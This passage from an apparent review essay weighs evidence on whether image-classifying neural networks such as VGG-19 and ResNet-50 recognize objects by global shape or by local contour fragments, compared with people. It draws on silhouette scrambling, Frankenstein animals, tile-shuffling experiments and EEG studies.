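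The result might also apply only to silhouettes. Jarvers and Neumann, in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, point out that a network could use both local and global shape in photographs, but only some of those features might carry over to unfamiliar black shapes. If the local features carry over better, the network will seem to ignore the arrangement of parts even though it uses arrangement in photographs. The experiment cannot rule this out, so it is safest to limit its conclusion to how VGG-19 recognizes silhouettes.

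### Parts that survive whole

Scrambling moves an object's parts but leaves much of each part intact. A hammer's head, for instance, has its own arrangement of curves, corners and straight edges, which stays the same if the head moves as a unit. A network could be sensitive to the arrangement of contours within a part and still recognize the scrambled hammer. According to *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022), networks learn how features are arranged, but only up to an intermediate scale.

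People can use large surviving parts too. Eight out of ten eventually named the scrambled violin, and one student reported seeing "some pieces of a broken guitar".

Given this objection, the scrambled objects show that VGG-19 tolerates misplaced parts, but not that it uses only short stretches of contour. To find the scale at which arrangement starts to matter, researchers need pieces of several sizes, which they can make by cutting photographs into tiles and shuffling them.

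### What a sawtooth edge adds

The teeth on the sawtooth silhouettes change short stretches of contour and leave the overall shape intact, which seems to fill this gap, but they also add texture. VGG-19's top five answers for these objects often included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers. Baker and colleagues see this as further evidence that local contours drive the network's answers, since a toothed edge looks rather like the edge of a curly coat.

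The simple classifier shows why the wrong answers are hard to interpret. Suppose it also has a detector for zigzag edges, which responds at 0.1 to the intact hammer and 0.9 to the sawtooth one, and that the score for "poodle" is this response multiplied by a weight of 4. The intact hammer then scores 0.4 for "poodle" and 5.3 for "hammer", while the sawtooth hammer scores 3.6 for "poodle" and 2.2 for "hammer". If these were the only two labels, the softmax would lower the probability of "hammer" from 99% to 20%. If the weight were 7, the sawtooth hammer would score 6.3 for "poodle", which is more than the 5.3 "hammer" would score even if the teeth had damaged none of the hammer's fragments. VGG-19 may have failed because familiar fragments disappeared, because fur-like edges appeared, or both.

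If the fur-like edges were responsible, the network might have represented the hammer's overall form but given it too little weight to affect its answer, which is the latency problem again. The sawtooth result is therefore good evidence that a fine change to the edge can override the overall form in VGG-19's answers, though it did not in people's. It is weaker evidence that the network lacks any representation of the overall form.

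VGG-19 had also failed on the straightened bear, whose edge had no teeth, so fur-like edges are probably not the whole explanation. But straight edges are evidence for manufactured objects, much as teeth are evidence for poodles. Every contour has some local form, so removing one kind of fragment always introduces another.

In a later experiment, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024, *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*) altered fine contour detail in a different way. They described the contours of animal silhouettes as sums of waves, in which slow waves carry the broad form and fast waves the fine detail. In one version they removed the waves above a cutoff, which left a smooth shape. In another they kept the strength of these waves but randomized their positions along the contour, so the edge had a natural amount of detail in the wrong places. The 68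 people did slightly worse with the misplaced detail than with the smooth shapes, but ResNet-50 and two vision transformers did significantly better. The networks also did better than on the smooth shapes when the added detail had a standard strength that carried no information about the animal.

This supports the objection about texture. The networks did better with detail that carried no information about the animal, apparently because it made the edge look more natural. Regular teeth presumably make the edge look less natural, so VGG-19 probably depends less on the exact fragments the teeth replaced than its failure suggests.

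People's success with sawtooth edges may also have another explanation. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which levels of detail people and networks use to recognize objects, by adding noise at one level at a time and recording how much recognition suffered. The networks used a range more than twice as wide as people's, regardless of architecture or training. Small teeth may fall outside the range that people use. If so, a hammer's toothed claw would look to them much like an ordinary one, and they could recognize the hammer by the claw's overall curve, which is still a local feature, without using the arrangement of the parts. The evidence that people rely on arrangement must therefore come from their failure with the scrambled objects.

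### Asking people to name a broken object

People's low scores on the scrambled objects depend partly on how the question was asked. The students wrote down what they had seen, and all of them pointed out that the scrambled objects were not real examples of the correct label. Someone who notices that a camel's parts are in the wrong places might reasonably not write "camel", whereas VGG-19 has to choose from a fixed list of labels. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* describes the same mismatch between free naming by people and fixed lists for models. One remedy, which *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* attributes to Firestone, is to match the tasks and give people and networks the same limitations.

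People would probably have scored higher if they had chosen between labels. In an experiment from *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people saw 48 artificial images that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". They chose between the network's top two labels without knowing which ranked higher, and 91% of them picked the top label more often than not. People could probably match a scrambled camel to "camel" in the same way. But the wrong options should include other animals with similar legs and necks, because this kind of agreement may depend on the alternatives. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested that possibility with wrong options that shared superficial features with the image.

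This objection weakens the claim that people cannot recognize scrambled objects, but people and VGG-19 still differ. People named the sawtooth objects freely too, with far more possible answers than the network had, and still got over 90% right. Their remarks about the scrambled objects show that they noticed the parts were wrongly arranged. VGG-19 could not make such remarks, but its probability for the correct label could have fallen sharply, as it did with the sawtooth edges.

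The students also had a full second to look, which gives the brain time to group parts and use feedback, whereas VGG-19 processes an image in a single pass. The experiment therefore compares VGG-19 with human vision as a whole. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* limited people to their fastest visual processing by showing pictures for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask of noise. With so little time, people might recognize a sawtooth camel less accurately.

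### Whether other networks fail on rough edges

Baker and colleagues tested only VGG-19 on the distorted silhouettes, because it had done better than AlexNet in the earlier experiments. Jarvers and Neumann later tested eight networks on 685 silhouettes made from photographs, both plain and with rough edges. To roughen the edges, they replaced a band five pixels wide along each contour with random black and white blotches. AlexNet and VGG-19 performed above chance on the plain silhouettes but not on the rough ones, which agrees with the 2018 result. But GoogLeNet, two versions of ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CORnet-S (a network modelled on the brain's visual system) stayed above chance on both. Convolutional networks therefore do not all fail completely on rough edges.

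All eight networks did far worse on silhouettes than on photographs, so staying above chance is a modest achievement. It also does not show that the successful networks used global shape, since they could have relied on fragments larger than the roughened band. Jarvers and Neumann consider this explanation but are not fully convinced, because CORnet-S has fewer layers than VGG-19 and its filters cover less of the image. The remaining network, BagNet-17, could not recognize even the plain silhouettes. Each of its units covers only 17 by 17 pixels, so its failure suggests that the other networks use larger contour fragments, though BagNet-17 may simply be worse with unfamiliar images.

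## Animal silhouettes cut in half and rejoined

The scrambling experiment used only six objects, five of them man-made, and moving their parts damaged some of their edges. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) reports a larger test with a gentler distortion. Baker and Elder made "Frankensteins" by cutting animal silhouettes across the middle, flipping one half left to right and rejoining the halves. Elder describes them as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places" in York University's announcement of the study, *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing*.

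### Making a Frankenstein silhouette

Baker and Elder showed each animal whole and in two altered versions, which Samet (2025) describes in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*. For the Frankenstein version, they flipped the top half and lined it up with the bottom half, so the animal stayed in one piece. For the fragmented version, they flipped the top half but shifted it sideways, so the halves touched without lining up.

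In a silhouette of a wolf facing left, the top half has the head on the left, then the back, then the tail, and the bottom half has the front legs on the left and the hind legs on the right. Flipping the top half left to right puts the head above the hind legs and the tail above the front legs. The contour keeps all its bumps and hollows, each as sharp as before. Only their order along the top of the animal and their position relative to the legs change.

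The halves fit together because flipping does not change the width of the cut. If the cut crosses the body in one unbroken stretch, the halves form a single closed contour. The only new local features are at the two ends of the seam, where the edge may bend slightly because the body slopes differently on its two sides. Scrambling an object into several parts creates more breaks, and each may remove a useful fragment or add a misleading one. The fragmented version has a similar flaw, since sliding the halves apart exposes part of the straight cut.

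Flipping turns each fragment in the top half into its mirror image. This should matter little to most of these networks, because standard ImageNet training flips photographs left to right at random. A network trained this way has seen about as many wolves facing right as left.

### People's accuracy fell and the networks' did not

People identified the Frankenstein animals significantly less accurately than the whole ones. The networks did equally well on both. People and networks all did worse on the fragmented animals, as one would expect if the exposed cut is itself a distraction.

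The task also answers the objection that people in the scrambling experiment may have been unwilling to name an object that looked wrong. In this task, people had to choose the nearest match from nine kinds of animal, even if the picture looked wrong.

The same networks lost accuracy when the halves were out of line and when the animals were upside down. Their accuracy therefore had room to fall on the Frankenstein animals too, so the lack of a drop there can't be explained by accuracy that was already too low.

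Baker and Elder tested several networks that might have been more like people. One was a ResNet trained on photographs repainted in the style of other images, which makes texture a poor guide to the label and raises shape bias. Another was CORnet, whose recurrent connections let it process its own output again before passing it on. They also tested vision transformers. Jarvers and Neumann report in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* that the result was the same for all of these architectures.

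The ResNet trained on repainted photographs is the most informative of these because its training moved it from texture towards shape, yet rearranging the shape still did not affect its accuracy. This is good evidence that a higher shape bias can come from greater use of local contours alone. The transformers show that a model able to compare distant parts of an image will not necessarily learn to do so.

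Baker and Elder also tested whether the networks could predict people's answers on individual trials. This is stricter than comparing averages, because two observers can both get 70% right while failing on different animals. York University reports that none of the networks predicted people's answers accurately. Some error is unavoidable because people don't always agree with one another, but the result fits the other evidence that people and networks were using different information.

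All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier. Baker and Elder's images are now part of Brain-Score, a widely used set of tests that compares models with brains and behaviour. Biscione and colleagues have since included a version of the Frankenstein manipulation in their public toolbox. They did not report results for it, but they ran a related test on fifteen networks, including ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers. They took objects made of simple parts and either changed the relation between the parts or moved a part without changing that relation. People are much more sensitive to the first change, but the networks' internal responses did not show this pattern.

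### Turning the animals upside down

Baker and Elder also showed all three versions upside down. Inversion makes it harder for people to see how the parts of a picture are arranged, an effect best known from faces. If people recognize a whole animal partly by the arrangement of its parts, inversion should reduce their accuracy more for whole animals than for Frankenstein animals, whose arrangement is already wrong. People's results followed this pattern. Inversion also reduced the networks' accuracy, but by the same amount for whole and Frankenstein animals.

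The size of the inversion effect is less informative than this comparison. Samet notes that inversion hurt the networks even more than it hurt people, but this need not mean that networks use the arrangement of parts, because turning a picture over also reverses the direction of every piece of contour. A curve that opened downwards now opens upwards, and a learned filter that matched it before may not match it now. Standard training includes left-to-right flips but not upside-down ones, so the networks had little training on these inverted fragments.

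Another possible explanation for people's smaller inversion effect with Frankenstein animals is that their accuracy was already lower on the upright versions, so it had less room to fall before reaching the 11% expected from guessing among nine choices. Samet also cites a 2025 study by Gerlach, who found large inversion effects for ordinary objects such as cups and chairs, which people can usually identify from local features. The inversion results therefore support the main finding but would be weak evidence without it. The fall in people's accuracy on upright Frankenstein animals is much harder to explain unless people use the arrangement of the parts.

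### Animals that look almost the same after flipping

Flipping half of a symmetrical shape doesn't change the shape. A bear sitting and facing the viewer has nearly the same outline on the left and right, so its Frankenstein version is almost identical to the original. Even a network fully sensitive to arrangement would still recognize it.

The effect of flipping on people's accuracy varied greatly between animals. For a later experiment on brain responses, Samet chose one group of silhouettes on which flipping had a strong effect and another on which it had almost none. Accuracy fell by 23 to 50% in the first group, with an average of 33.9%. In the second group the average fall was 1.4%, and people did slightly better with the Frankenstein version of at least one animal.

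Symmetry is probably only one reason for the difference. Some animals have a feature, such as an elephant's trunk, that is so distinctive that its position hardly matters. People can recognize these animals from a fragment, much as networks do under the local contour feature hypothesis.

Either way, including animals that flipping barely affects will shrink the average effect. In a test with equal numbers from Samet's two groups, people's average fall would be about 18%, roughly half the fall for the strongly affected animals. People showed an effect even with these animals included, so the true effect of rearranging an animal is probably larger than Baker and Elder's average. Including them could hide a small effect in the networks, but not one as large as people's, because the networks and people classified the same pictures. A better test would compare people and networks on the strongly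 affected animals only. Another option is to use the pairs of pictures from *When Models See Wholes*, in which the same pieces form two different objects.

### How much a black silhouette can reveal

A silhouette shows nothing inside the bounding contour, so the Frankenstein experiment tests only the use of that contour's arrangement. The people tested had no more information from the images than the networks did. In a photograph, a wolf's eyes, muzzle and fur also show where its head is and which way it faces, and a network may use the arrangement of those features even if it ignores the arrangement of the contour.

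Jarvers and Neumann tried to connect silhouettes with photographs by looking inside the networks. Their 685 silhouettes came from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the exact region of each object. They used only photographs with a single object in full view, so each silhouette had a matching photograph. To make the Frankenstein versions, they cut each silhouette at the height of its centre of mass and flipped the bottom half. This is essentially Baker and Elder's manipulation, because flipping the bottom half gives the mirror image of flipping the top half.

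Jarvers and Neumann first tested how well the networks classified the pictures. The networks chose among 1,000 ImageNet labels, while PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, so the researchers used a dictionary of word meanings to match labels to classes. "Magpie", for instance, counted as "bird", but "envelope" matched no class and always counted as wrong. They scored only each network's first choice.

Chance accuracy depended on what a network tended to guess. A network that labelled every picture as some kind of bird would score 11.8%, because 81 of the 685 pictures showed birds, and one that always answered with a fish would score zero. Jarvers and Neumann therefore shuffled each network's answers among the pictures 10,000 times and checked whether its actual score was higher than the shuffled ones. Every network except BagNet-17 beat chance on both whole and Frankenstein silhouettes.

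These networks did much worse on silhouettes than Baker and Elder's. Jarvers and Neumann suggest that their silhouettes were harder because they produced them automatically from ordinary photographs, whereas earlier researchers had chosen theirs by hand. Accuracy this low makes any further loss from flipping difficult to detect, so Baker and Elder's result is stronger evidence about the effect of flipping.

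### Responses inside the networks

Jarvers and Neumann then compared each layer's responses to the silhouettes with its responses to the matching photographs, using much the same method that Singer and colleagues had applied to drawings. Agreement between the two sets of responses is high when objects that produce similar responses as photographs also do so as silhouettes. Jarvers and Neumann repeated the comparison for Frankenstein silhouettes and for silhouettes with roughened edges.

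In AlexNet and VGG-19, which pass information straight from one layer to the next, most layers showed no agreement above chance between silhouettes and photographs. The final fully connected layers showed above-chance agreement for whole and Frankenstein silhouettes but not for rough-edged ones, as the local contour feature hypothesis predicts. As an exception, three of AlexNet's middle layers showed some agreement for rough-edged silhouettes, but it disappeared in later layers.

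In the middle layers of GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, by contrast, responses to all three kinds of silhouette agreed with responses to photographs. GoogLeNet processes each image region through several filters of different sizes in parallel. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and CORnet-S applies the same filters repeatedly. Jarvers and Neumann suggest that these designs let a network compare each place in the image with its surroundings, which may be a simple version of how the brain groups contours. They conclude that such networks show "a weak selectivity for global shape".

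The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Agreement for rough-edged silhouettes shows that these layers respond to something larger than the five-pixel roughened band. If the layers were also sensitive to global shape, flipping half of the animal should have reduced the agreement, but Jarvers and Neumann found no systematic difference between whole and Frankenstein silhouettes. They acknowledge in their discussion that these networks "seem to be insensitive to global shape". This is compatible with the earlier conclusion only if "global" there means larger than a few pixels. Sensitivity to contour fragments of intermediate size would explain all of these results.

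Receptive fields may also explain where in the network the effect appeared. In ResNet-50, agreement for all three kinds of silhouette appeared after the third of the four main groups of layers. Jarvers and Neumann point out that this group has the most shortcuts. But the receptive field also grows from 91 to 267 pixels within this group, according to a layer-by-layer calculation, so the group's last units are the first whose receptive fields can cover a whole image. The network may have needed these larger receptive fields to respond to large fragments, whether or not the shortcuts helped.

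Jarvers and Neumann also describe a study by Islam and colleagues, who trained decoders to outline and label the object in a photograph using a network's internal responses. The decoders often found the correct outline but assigned different parts of one object to different classes. Such mistakes should be rare if the network represents the whole object.

The vision transformer's results are harder to interpret. In several middle layers, its responses even to photographs with the background removed did not agree with its responses to the originals, yet it classified 65.1% of these photographs correctly, more than any other network. Jarvers and Neumann suspect that the large white areas disturbed its comparisons between distant parts of the image. The method may have missed information that the network was using, at least for this model.

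### Slow and fast variation along a contour

Flipping half an animal silhouette is an all-or-nothing change. Baker and colleagues had finer control in their 2024 experiment with misplaced contour detail because they used Fourier descriptors, which describe each contour as a sum of slow and fast waves. The slowest waves rise and fall only a few times around the contour.

Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where along the contour its peaks fall. A simple shape shows why both matter. Suppose the distance from the centre to the edge in direction θ is

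r(θ) = 1 + 0.3 cos(2θ) + 0.2 cos(3θ − φ)

where φ is the phase of the second wave. With φ = 0°, the shape extends 1.5 units to the right and 1.1 to the left, and 0.7 both up and down. With φ = 90°, it extends 1.3 units to either side, 0.5 up and 0.9 down. The amplitudes are the same, but the first shape is heavier at one end and the second hangs below its centre. Animals with legs need a version that uses the coordinates of the contour instead of a single radius, but amplitude and phase work in the same way.

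Baker and colleagues report that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than networks trained on ImageNet. A slow wave extends around the whole contour, so it can't be measured from a short stretch of edge. This fits the Frankenstein results well, because flipping half an animal preserves nearly all the small bends but moves the large bulges relative to one another.

The 2024 experiment also helps to separate amplitude from phase. The networks had done better when the waves above a cutoff had random phases than when those waves were removed, partly because the edges looked more natural. But the two vision transformers did better still when the waves with random phases had each animal's own amplitudes instead of standard ones. They could apparently use how strongly a contour varied at each scale even though the variation was in the wrong places, which is closer to recognizing a texture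 than a shape.

People did slightly worse with the misplaced waves and gained nothing from the amplitudes alone. Baker and colleagues conclude that people depend critically on the phase of the slow waves. The small decline is consistent with this, because people still had all the waves below the cutoff in their proper places. But using slow waves doesn't necessarily mean using the arrangement of parts. A smoothed elephant still has a trunk, and a person might recognize the elephant from that one large curve.

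### Brain responses to Frankenstein animals

If people are sensitive to the arrangement of a contour, their brains should respond differently to whole and Frankenstein animals. Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025), in *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, looked for this difference using scalp electrodes. They alternated two kinds of silhouette, showing each for half a second, while people looked at a cross in the centre of the screen.

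Alternating the two kinds of picture isolates the brain's response to the difference between them. If the brain responds identically to both kinds, its signal repeats every half second and contains only frequencies of 2, 4, 6 cycles per second and so on. If the responses differ, the full pattern repeats only once a second, which adds frequencies of 1, 3 and 5 cycles per second. Samet analysed the signals at 1 and 3 cycles per second from electrodes over the back of the head and over each temple.

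In 30 people, the response to Frankenstein animals appeared over the right temporal cortex and peaked at about 350 milliseconds. Samet and colleagues report that it occurred only for animals that people found much harder to recognize after flipping, and that it disappeared when the pictures were turned upside down. The response might reflect a brain mechanism that uses the arrangement of parts. Its timing would also allow for feedback between brain areas, which a purely feed-forward network lacks.

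The statistics in Samet's thesis are much less convincing than this description suggests. The main analysis found no significant effect of brain region, orientation or strength of the flipping effect, and no significant interaction between them. Samet then ran 24 tests, and only one was significant (p = 0.046). If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 71%. The tests were not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but one marginal result out of 24 is still weak evidence. Also, finding a significant response to upright animals but not to inverted ones does not show that the two responses differ.

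A companion experiment with 32 people gave a much clearer result. It paired whole animals with artificial shapes that had the same local curvature statistics but did not resemble any animal. The brain's response to the difference was strong, especially over the right temporal cortex, and was significantly weaker when the animals were upside down. Local curvature statistics cannot explain this response. But only the animals were familiar, and Samet acknowledges that familiarity may have contributed. Frankenstein animals control for familiarity better because both pictures in a pair look like animals, but that similarity may also be why the response to them was so small.

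## Photographs cut into tiles and shuffled

The experimenter cuts a photograph into a grid of square tiles and rearranges them at random. This keeps the contents of each tile, including the eyes, fur and markings that silhouettes leave out. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller tiles can show how small they must be before shuffling affects recognition.

### What shuffling destroys at each tile size

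Most of these networks take images 224 pixels wide, so the tiles in a 4×4 grid are 56 pixels wide. Each row of the image has 223 pairs of side-by-side pixels, and the three vertical cuts separate only 3 of them, or 1.3%. A random shuffle therefore keeps nearly all short stretches of edge intact but scrambles the layout. On average, only one of the 16 tiles stays in its original place, and only 1.2 of the 24 pairs of neighbouring tiles still touch along the same side.

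Larger features are less likely to stay intact, because a feature survives only if no cut crosses it. A square feature 28 pixels wide, perhaps an eye with the fur around it, can start at 197 positions across the image, and 116 of these (29 in each of the four tiles), or 59%, avoid the vertical cuts. The feature must also avoid the horizontal cuts, so the share that survives is 59% of 59%, or 35%.

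| Grid | Tile width in pixels | Pixel pairs cut in each row | 28-pixel squares left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | about 75 | 2 of 223 | 53% |
| 4×4 | 56 | 3 of 223 | 35% |
| 6×6 | about 37 | 5 of 223 | 10% |
| 8×8 | 28 | 7 of 223 | 0.2% |

Tile shuffling therefore tests more than arrangement. A network that fails on a 6×6 shuffle may depend on the layout of the whole object or on features about as large as the tiles.

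Researchers have usually interpreted lower accuracy on shuffled images as a sign of greater reliance on global structure, as *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) does. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that shuffling hurt adversarially trained networks, which are taught to withstand tiny changes designed to mislead them, more than ordinary ones. By this interpretation, the result suggests that adversarial training increases the use of global structure. When the images were cut into an 8×8 grid, however, all the networks performed about equally well, largely because so little usable information was left.

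### People and networks on the same shuffled photographs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared 12 models with 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They weakened one kind of information at a time. Shuffling a 3×3 grid of tiles disrupted global shape, and shuffling a 6×6 grid disrupted local shape. A smoothing filter removed fine texture but kept strong edges, and converting the photographs to grey removed colour.

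People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of sixteen names or "not clear". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Burgert and colleagues used written names because Geirhos and colleagues had labelled their answer buttons with small silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape.

The table gives the share of each viewer's original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match photographs with captions.

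| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
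| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture and nearly three quarters when they shuffled 6×6 tiles. In a separate test, local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Local shape mattered unusually little for zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls.

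The comparison between shape and texture is not quite even, though. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced the networks' performance more. Their measure of shape also compares edges at the same position before and after the change, so it counts a tile that has only moved as lost shape.

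The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, even though that shuffle can separate a dog's head from its legs. It kept only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle, which keeps 98% of side-by-side pixel pairs together but breaks most features the size of an eye or an ear. This network apparently needs features that are larger than a short piece of edge but smaller than the object.

Both shuffles reduced people's accuracy less than the basic ResNet-50's. If a larger loss meant heavier reliance on arrangement, people would rely on it less than the network does, which contradicts the results with Frankenstein silhouettes. People can probably do without the arrangement because photographs contain so many other cues. One tile may show most of a dog's face, which is enough to name the dog. Naming shuffled photographs therefore tests whether a viewer needs the arrangement, not whether the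 viewer would use it in an intact picture.

*Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) found a result closer to that of the silhouette experiments. It compared shuffled tiles with other distortions, such as shuffling the pixels within each tile, which keeps the rough layout but destroys the detail. People tended to do better when the image kept its overall structure, while networks tended to do better when it kept its local structure.

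### Why newer models cope better

One version of ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, and the other kept 62%. Both have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. CLIP stayed within about three percentage points of people on all four changes, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions made it more like people.

ConvNeXtV2 may be nearly as close to people as CLIP is. Burgert and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they instead took each model's most probable category as its answer, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, compared with 76.3% for people. This second rule is probably fairer, since people could also choose a category without being sure.

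This resemblance does not show that newer models use arrangement as people do, because modern training may have made them less dependent on arrangement rather than better at using it. Many of them used CutMix in training, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another and teaches the network to name both objects. A network that learns to recognize an object from a rectangular piece should also do well on shuffled tiles. All seven models that kept more than 60% of their accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle had trained with CutMix, while four of the other five had not, according to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list. They acknowledge that similarities between training and test images may have affected their results.

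### Seams between the tiles

Shuffling also adds sharp, straight edges to a photograph, because tiles that don't belong together usually don't match where they meet. In an 8×8 grid, seven of these seams run across the image in each direction. A network that is sensitive to local contours might fail because of the seams, even if the arrangement of the tiles had no effect on it.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use shuffled pictures as a control for objects. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons* therefore also tested neurons on intact objects with a grid drawn over them. Burgert and colleagues ran a similar test on networks. They shuffled each photograph, copied a two-pixel-wide strip along every seam, and pasted the strips onto the intact photograph. The table compares the share of accuracy left after each change.

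| Network | Grid | Seams pasted on intact photograph | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling always did more harm than the seams alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that seams don't explain the whole effect, but the seams may explain a lot of it. In the 4×4 grid, the ResNet-50 with modern training lost 16 percentage points when the tiles were shuffled and 13 from the seams alone. The basic ResNet-50 lost 45 points from shuffling and 19 from the seams alone. Only ConvNeXtV2 was largely unaffected by the seams.

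These figures probably overstate the effect of seams. A real seam is a single edge, but a pasted strip has an edge on each side and one down the middle. The strips also interrupt the object's own contours. Still, the results for the two ResNets show that experimenters can't safely attribute a drop in accuracy after shuffling to the changed arrangement unless they also measure the effect of the seams.

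### Shuffling features inside a network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck avoided seams by shuffling a network's features instead of the image's pixels. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, they trained a base network whose final units each covered a limited square of the image, then froze its weights. They made five such networks, with squares 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. A second network combined the base network's features across the image. Because the base network always processed an intact image, shuffling its features afterwards created no false edges.

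The experiments used ImageNet and two other image collections, one with about 37,000 colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal and one with about 75,000 sketches of 125 kinds of object. The sketches have contours but no surface texture, so a network has to recognize them by shape.

The main comparison was between two versions of a second network. The first received the features in their proper places, and the other received them in a shuffled order that stayed the same throughout training. Both could learn which features were present, but only the first could easily learn how they were arranged. When the base network's squares were 11 or 23 pixels wide, adding the first version improved the recognition of sketches considerably, and the second improved it less. On the two collections of photographs, the first version improved recognition slightly and the second did not improve it.

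The improvement might have come from the extra layers alone. To check, Farahat and colleagues trained another version of the second network that processed each position separately, so it could not combine features from different places. This version helped only slightly. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use the arrangement of separate features, and they do so most when they can't get the answer from texture.

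Farahat and colleagues also shuffled the features of networks that had been trained without shuffling. Accuracy fell a little for the animal photographs and a lot for the sketches. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions lowered accuracy much less, so most of the drop came from losing the wider layout rather than from the shuffling itself.

#### Differences between categories

The effect of shuffling also varied greatly between ImageNet categories. For each category that the network had recognized reliably, Farahat and colleagues divided the network's score after shuffling by its score before. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling made no difference. With squares 11 pixels wide, the ratios ran from 0.05 to 0.91. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected categories, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were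 among the most affected. For the collection of animal photographs, the ratios ran only from 0.61 to 0.96.

Farahat and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Experimenters who test different objects can reach different conclusions about the same network. In silhouettes, VGG-19 had recognized artifacts better than animals, which Baker and colleagues attributed to distinctive local contours. In photographs, recognition may depend more on the arrangement of parts for artifacts such as locomotives than for animals, because fur and markings identify animals regardless of arrangement.

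#### Arrangement up to an intermediate scale

Widening the base network's squares beyond 47 pixels brought little further improvement, even for sketches. A square of that size is about a fifth as wide as the image and covers 4.4% of its area. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks learn the arrangement of features within regions of about this size, and they found no evidence that networks put together an object's global shape.

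In a second test that supports this, Farahat and colleagues cropped each picture repeatedly, keeping three quarters of the width and height each time, until the network could no longer name the object in any of the smaller crops. Five crops reduce a picture 224 pixels wide to 53 pixels. The network with the largest squares could name objects from smaller crops than the network with the smallest squares. To recognize a zebra, it needed only the face or some of the stripes. A larger unit can learn a more specific feature, and one such feature can be enough to identify the object.

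Farahat and colleagues think intermediate features are the most useful for labelling photographs. A tiny feature, such as a short curve, appears in objects of many categories. A very large one, such as the complete outline of a horse in a certain pose, identifies a horse almost perfectly but is missing from most pictures of horses. An intermediate feature, such as a horse's head, is specific enough to be informative and common enough to be worth learning.

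This finding requires a change to the strict version of the local contour feature hypothesis, because networks can use the way contour fragments fit together within a region about a fifth of the image wide. The hypothesis still holds up well across the whole object. The revised version also explains why VGG-19 coped with scrambled silhouettes, in which many parts stayed whole. The exact limit is less certain because 47 pixels is about a fifth of the image's width, not the object's. A square of that size would cover most of a bird that takes up a quarter of the photograph's width.

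### Detecting a disrupted structure

Naming is not the only way to test for sensitivity to arrangement. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested whether networks and people can tell an intact picture from one with the same texture but a disrupted structure. They made two disrupted versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs. Each version began as random noise, and a program adjusted its pixels until it matched the photograph on a set of statistics from a VGG network. For any two features i and j in a layer, the statistic is

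G<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(p) × F<sub>j</sub>(p)

where F<sub>i</sub>(p) is the response of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so it measures how strongly two features occur together but not where. An owl's eye contributes the same amount in the upper left as in the lower right. The disrupted pictures contain no tiles and therefore no seams.

In each trial, the viewer had to pick the odd one out from the photograph and its two disrupted versions. For networks, Wen and colleagues counted the picture whose final features were least similar, on average, to those of the other two as the network's choice. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 32 people saw the pictures for 0.8 seconds and completed 16,800 trials in total. To stop them from just looking for the intact photograph, Wen and colleagues added a trial every ten trials that showed a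 photograph, its mirror image and a disrupted picture, with the disrupted picture as the right answer.

| Viewer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained only on repainted photographs | 52.6% |
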